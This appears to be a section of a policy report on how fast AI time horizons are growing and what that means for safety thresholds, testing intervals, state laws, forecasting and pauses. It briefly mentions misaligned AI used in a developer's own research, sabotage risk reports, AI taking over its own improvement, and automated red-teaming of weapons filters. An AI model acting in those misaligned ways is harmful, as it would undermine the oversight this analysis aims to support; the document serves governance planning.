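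### Rising use inside companies

Supporters of the benchmarks can also point to rising measures from actual work. RLI's best score grew more than eightfold in about a year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. The Rundown AI adds that experiments per active experimenter in August were the highest since OpenAI began tracking the figure in January 2025.

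These company figures are weaker evidence than RLI's scores. OpenAI's researchers had more computing power as well as better agents, and the company had no control group. Udinmwen reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Agents can also run many experiments that yield no useful findings, as the failed runs in Epoch AI's test show. Higher output also doesn't necessarily mean more automation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test.

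Anthropic's agents may perform closer to their benchmark scores on real work than OpenAI's do. Fable 5.2's lead in Epoch AI's test makes this plausible, but Naam could not check it because Anthropic has published less detailed data.

### Measurements that would decide the question

The most useful evidence would come from repeated trials on unchanged tasks. Epoch AI proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and testing AI on them at intervals. Tasks that models have learned to do should stay in the set. Removing them, as Epoch AI did with the chart-making task, makes sense when the aim is to find remaining weaknesses, but it hides progress. The graders should also see some human work without knowing who produced it, so that the testers can tell if grading becomes stricter or more lenient over time.

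The set needs to be much larger than 11 tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 290 tasks in each round. Repeating the same tasks can reduce this number. At RLI's average price, commissioning 290 new projects would cost about $183,000, plus grading.

Companies could make their internal data more informative by drawing a random sample from all their research tasks, including those that nobody would normally delegate. Before an agent starts, two people who know the project should estimate how long the task would take them. Researchers should do some of the tasks themselves to check the estimates. Companies could then publish unaided successes, assisted successes, failures and uncertain outcomes separately, and record the hours people spent checking and repairing the agent's work.

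To find out whether the gap is constant, testers would need to run the same models on METR's tasks and the workplace tasks on the same dates. They should include at least one old model in every round, because a change in its score would mean the test had changed. If the gap is now a factor of 33 and doubles every 7.4 months, it will be a factor of about 100 after a year. If each measurement of the gap is accurate to within a factor of 1.5, a year would be long enough to distinguish this growth from a constant gap.

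## What the rate of gains implies for safety and governance planning

Developers and governments can't wait for researchers to settle whether the gap between tests and real work is constant, because safeguards take time to prepare. Their plans usually use a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer or government requires further safeguards. Work on the safeguards has to begin while models are still below the threshold, and the faster models are improving, the further below it that work has to begin.

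### From a rate to a deadline

Suppose that a safeguard takes L months to prepare and that ability doubles every d months. Ability will double L/d times during the work, so the work must start when models reach the warning level

$$W = \frac{C}{2^{L/d}}$$

where C is the capability threshold.

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to prepare and must be ready when the 50% time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a working month. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it grows 3.3-fold in that time, so work must start when the horizon is about 49 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold, and work must start when the horizon is about 16 hours.

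A planner who assumes a doubling time of d₀ when the true one is d will have L × d/d₀ months between the warning and the threshold, instead of L:

| Assumed doubling time | True doubling time | Work starts at | Time until threshold | Safeguard ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 49 hours | 12 months | On time |
| 7 months | 3.6 months | 49 hours | 6.2 months | 5.8 months late |
| 3.6 months | 3 months | 16 hours | 10 months | 2 months late |
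| 3.6 months | 7 months | 16 hours | 23.3 months | 11.3 months early |

A planner who assumes a doubling time of 7 months when the true figure is 3.6 would see models reach about 490 hours, three times the threshold, before the safeguard was ready. The opposite mistake wastes money and may hold back useful products. If the harm would be severe, it makes sense to plan on the shorter doubling time.

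Errors in the level of the time horizon usually matter less than errors in its slope. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, argues that it makes no difference whether the best model's horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and that policymakers should watch the slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, mistaking 16 hours for 12 would delay the warning by only about six weeks. But if the estimates of how long the tasks take humans are wrong by a factor of 2.3, as they could be, the warning may come more than four months late.

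By this calculation, the frontier has already passed the 16-hour warning point. GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, this implies that the frontier crossed 16 hours around April 2026 and will reach 160 hours around April 2027. A safeguard that takes 12 months and was started in December 2026 would be eight months late. Even in April 2026, METR could hardly have given a clear warning, because by early May it considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

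The threshold could also be too high. Cotra points out that people divide month-long software projects into shorter pieces. If agents could do this well, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, but a planner who took the possibility seriously would set the threshold at 80 hours and have 3.6 months (one doubling time) less to prepare.

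The preparation time is uncertain too, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) illustrates. In February, the company set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. It allowed about ten and a half months and finished in seven and a half. With a 160-hour threshold and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the shorter preparation time would raise the warning level from 22 hours to 38.

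Anthropic met the goal with an automated system. If AI shortens the preparation of safeguards by the same factor as the doubling time, L/d stays the same and so does the warning level. Some steps, such as bug bounties, will be hard to shorten, though. Those in Anthropic's comparison ran for almost five months, and a faster model can't make outsiders report their findings sooner.

### How developers set thresholds

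OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework's definitions of High capability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

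These definitions describe the harm but give no test score to put into the formula. OpenAI has to judge which results amount to meaningful assistance, and a small difference in that judgement could move the warning by months. The company does try to act before a model crosses a threshold. It says it set out stronger safeguards, testing and security in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, and is now applying the same principle to cybersecurity.

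Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the latest listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

The research threshold is unusual because a rate of progress can trigger it. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider it met if it sees AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, or expects them to, plausibly because of automated research. At that rate, two years of baseline progress would take one year. If normal progress were equivalent to using nine times as much computing power each year, the doubled rate would be equivalent to using 81 times as much.

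Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research work would now have to speed up roughly ten times. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, research work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but the model is rough and people are poor judges of their own speed.

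A rate threshold is hard to apply because estimating a rate takes several models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the speed-up at about two times, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. That interval is too wide to show whether the speed-up has passed two.

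*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's whole research effort. Still, almost four months had passed since 15 July, long enough for time horizons to double. One of the policy's better features is therefore that it allows the company to act on what it expects as well as what it has observed.

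### Retesting and the state laws

Even a well-placed warning level can't help until somebody runs the test. If tests are R months apart, a model may cross the level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. To allow for this, the planner has to add R to the preparation time:

$$W = \frac{C}{2^{(L+R)/d}}$$

In the example with a doubling time of 3.6 months, testing every three months lowers the warning level from 16 hours to 9, and testing every six months lowers it to 5.

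Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Rushed tests can miss abilities, so the company had a reason for the change, but it doubled the interval in the same month that, according to Epoch AI, the time horizons METR measures for AI models began to grow faster.

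The first policy also included a "6x scaling buffer" as a safety margin, but Anthropic's methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Even a measurable buffer would have run out sooner as progress sped up. If the buffer refers to the same kind of scale-up as Anthropic's ninefold example, it would last almost ten months at the normal rate and five at the doubled rate.

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The deadline for internal models starts at that determination, so it doesn't limit how long the company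 takes to recognise the greater risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

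This table shows how much a time horizon would grow during each interval:

| Interval | Length | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York incident report | 72 hours | 1% | 2% |
| California incident report | 15 days | 5% | 10% |
| Anthropic analysis of an internal model | 30 days | 10% | 21% |
| Anthropic Risk Report, shortest interval | 3 months | 35% | 78% |
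| Anthropic Risk Report, longest interval | 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Illinois audit | 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

The incident deadlines are short enough at either rate, but they start only after an incident. An annual audit can check whether a company followed its own procedures, which change slowly. It's a poor way to find out what the models can do, since the frontier time horizon could grow from 16 hours to 160 between two audits. The governor of Illinois signed the law in July 2026, and the audit requirement begins about a year and a half later. At the faster rate, horizons would grow about 30-fold in that time.

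These laws also rely on the companies' own plans. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice. Using company frameworks lets the rules adapt faster than legislatures can, but it also lets a company lengthen its testing interval, as Anthropic did in 2024. A regulator could limit this by basing the maximum interval on the size of the gain instead of a number of months, for example by requiring one test for every 1.5-fold gain. This would require testing about every four months at the slower rate and every two months at the faster one.

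### How past forecasts fared

All these calculations rely on a forecast of the doubling time, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised this to a guess of more than 100 hours. If the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, it will reach about 84 hours by the end of the year. The revised guess would then be a little high, but much closer than the original.

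Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular achievements. In each of five fields, she gave one achievement an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and another a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of mid-August. Maths was well ahead of the forecasts, and several AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on track, and no AI had organised a 100-guest wedding. Cotra thought milestones overall were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. At that pace, a milestone expected in 12 months arrives in eight or nine. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so the forecasts may have underestimated progress on messier work by less.

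Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

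| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
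| AI solves a famous open maths problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that steady progress can take a score from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%. After correcting both mistakes, Todd forecast more accurately.

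Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, where the actual score was 72.6%, and were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. "Almost everyone" is therefore too strong for forecasts a year ahead, though the clear misses were again too low.

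A planner could correct for this record by assuming that progress will be a third faster than forecast. That seems sensible for now, but forecasters learn from their mistakes, so applying the same correction to their newer forecasts could overestimate the pace. It would be safer to update the estimated doubling time after every major release and keep some margin for a further speed-up.

### Trends, triggers and slow adoption

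Planning on the trend gives people a date to work with before any test has shown danger, which matters most for slow work such as passing a law. But the date depends on which trend they choose. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* projects that AI will complete year-long tasks in 2031, assuming the length of tasks it can complete doubles every seven months. It also notes that this length may have been doubling every 3.5 months since 2024. At that rate, AI would complete year-long tasks around the end of 2028.

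Planning is harder if the doubling time changes. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, models would go from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks in about nine and a half months instead of 12. Cotra thinks faster AI research could speed up further research in this way, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If progress slowed instead, a plan with fixed dates would restrict models before they needed it.

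Other planners wait for a trigger in a particular domain, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with biological weapons. This avoids applying a software trend to biology, where progress may be faster or slower. If progress stalls below the trigger, nobody has to act, but if it speeds up, a fixed trigger leaves less time than intended. The 49-hour trigger gives 12 months at the old rate and six at the new one.

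Triggers also fail when models skip the intermediate results that would set them off. On AISI's well-defended simulated network, models went from never breaking in to always doing so within one generation, so no intermediate result gave a warning. A test that has become too easy cannot reliably trigger anything either. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR instead judged from all the evidence, including the trend, that the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. A trigger for the next model would have needed harder tasks, or a requirement to act whenever the tests could not rule that ability out.

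Anthropic has already used a rule like this. In February, it said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for automated research was becoming harder and more subjective. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but published a sabotage risk report because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's effects on society depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations adopt it. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, but add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. On this view, a sudden rise in benchmark scores is a poor reason for drastic policy, and governments should make society more resilient to many kinds of harm.

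Some of the evidence supports their view. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But most forecasters underestimated adoption, expecting AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

Slow adoption gives schools and employers time to adjust, even if capabilities suddenly improve faster. It offers much less protection against a small group that uses a model to attack a power grid, or a developer that relies on a misaligned model in its own research, because neither threat depends on wider adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is therefore reasonable for retraining programmes, and its emphasis on resilience would also help after an attack. For safeguards against severe misuse, planners should use the trend in capabilities to decide when to start work and test results to decide when restrictions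 apply.

### Slowing down to gain time

Planners can also try to slow progress itself. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a 30 November essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. In the example where the safeguard was 5.8 months late, a six-week pause would cover about a quarter of the shortfall, but only for Anthropic's models. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

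That is why Amodei wants rules that apply to everyone. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he is open to limiting the computing power available for AI research, but prefers to block the training and release of new models until their safeguards are ready. The second approach rewards companies for preparing safeguards faster and works without a forecast of the doubling time, though the regulator must be able to tell whether the safeguards work. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists the other proposals for legislation in Amodei's essay, including mandatory testing and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

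Anthropic says in its policy that it will not promise to pause alone because, if careful developers stopped and others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is fair, but every leading company can make it, so it is a better justification for common rules than for any one company carrying on.

### When the measurements are secret

Regulators can use these methods only if they can see the scores, and for military systems they usually can't. The US Air Force has withheld the win–loss record of its AI dogfights, and Helsing has published no score for its agent. A parliament might want rules for AI-flown fighters in place 12 months before the fighters reached some agreed score. The score at which the rules were due would depend on the doubling time, which the parliament wouldn't know. If scores doubled every 20 months, as for Tesla's driving software,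 the rules would be due at about a third below the agreed score. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the rules would be due at 90% below it. The parliament also wouldn't know the current score, so it couldn't tell whether the fighters had already passed either point.

Some government bodies do get better information. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute works closely with Britain's defence science agencies and passes its findings to national security partners. But the factsheet describes tests of leading AI models. A defence ministry that learns how well these models write software still has to measure how well its own aircraft perform. Legislators and foreign governments may see neither the institute's findings nor the ministry's measurements.

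Commercial secrecy has already affected what outsiders could plan for. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR later calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A regulator who read only the public version could reasonably have thought that the twofold threshold was some way off.

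A partial remedy could follow METR's agreement with Anthropic, which let Anthropic redact non-public information but let METR say whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A defence ministry could give cleared reviewers similar terms and let them publish the yearly change in an agent's rating and whether the rating had passed an agreed warning level. Without at least this information, outsiders have to assume a short doubling time and start early, or they may not learn that a system has passed the threshold until somebody uses it.
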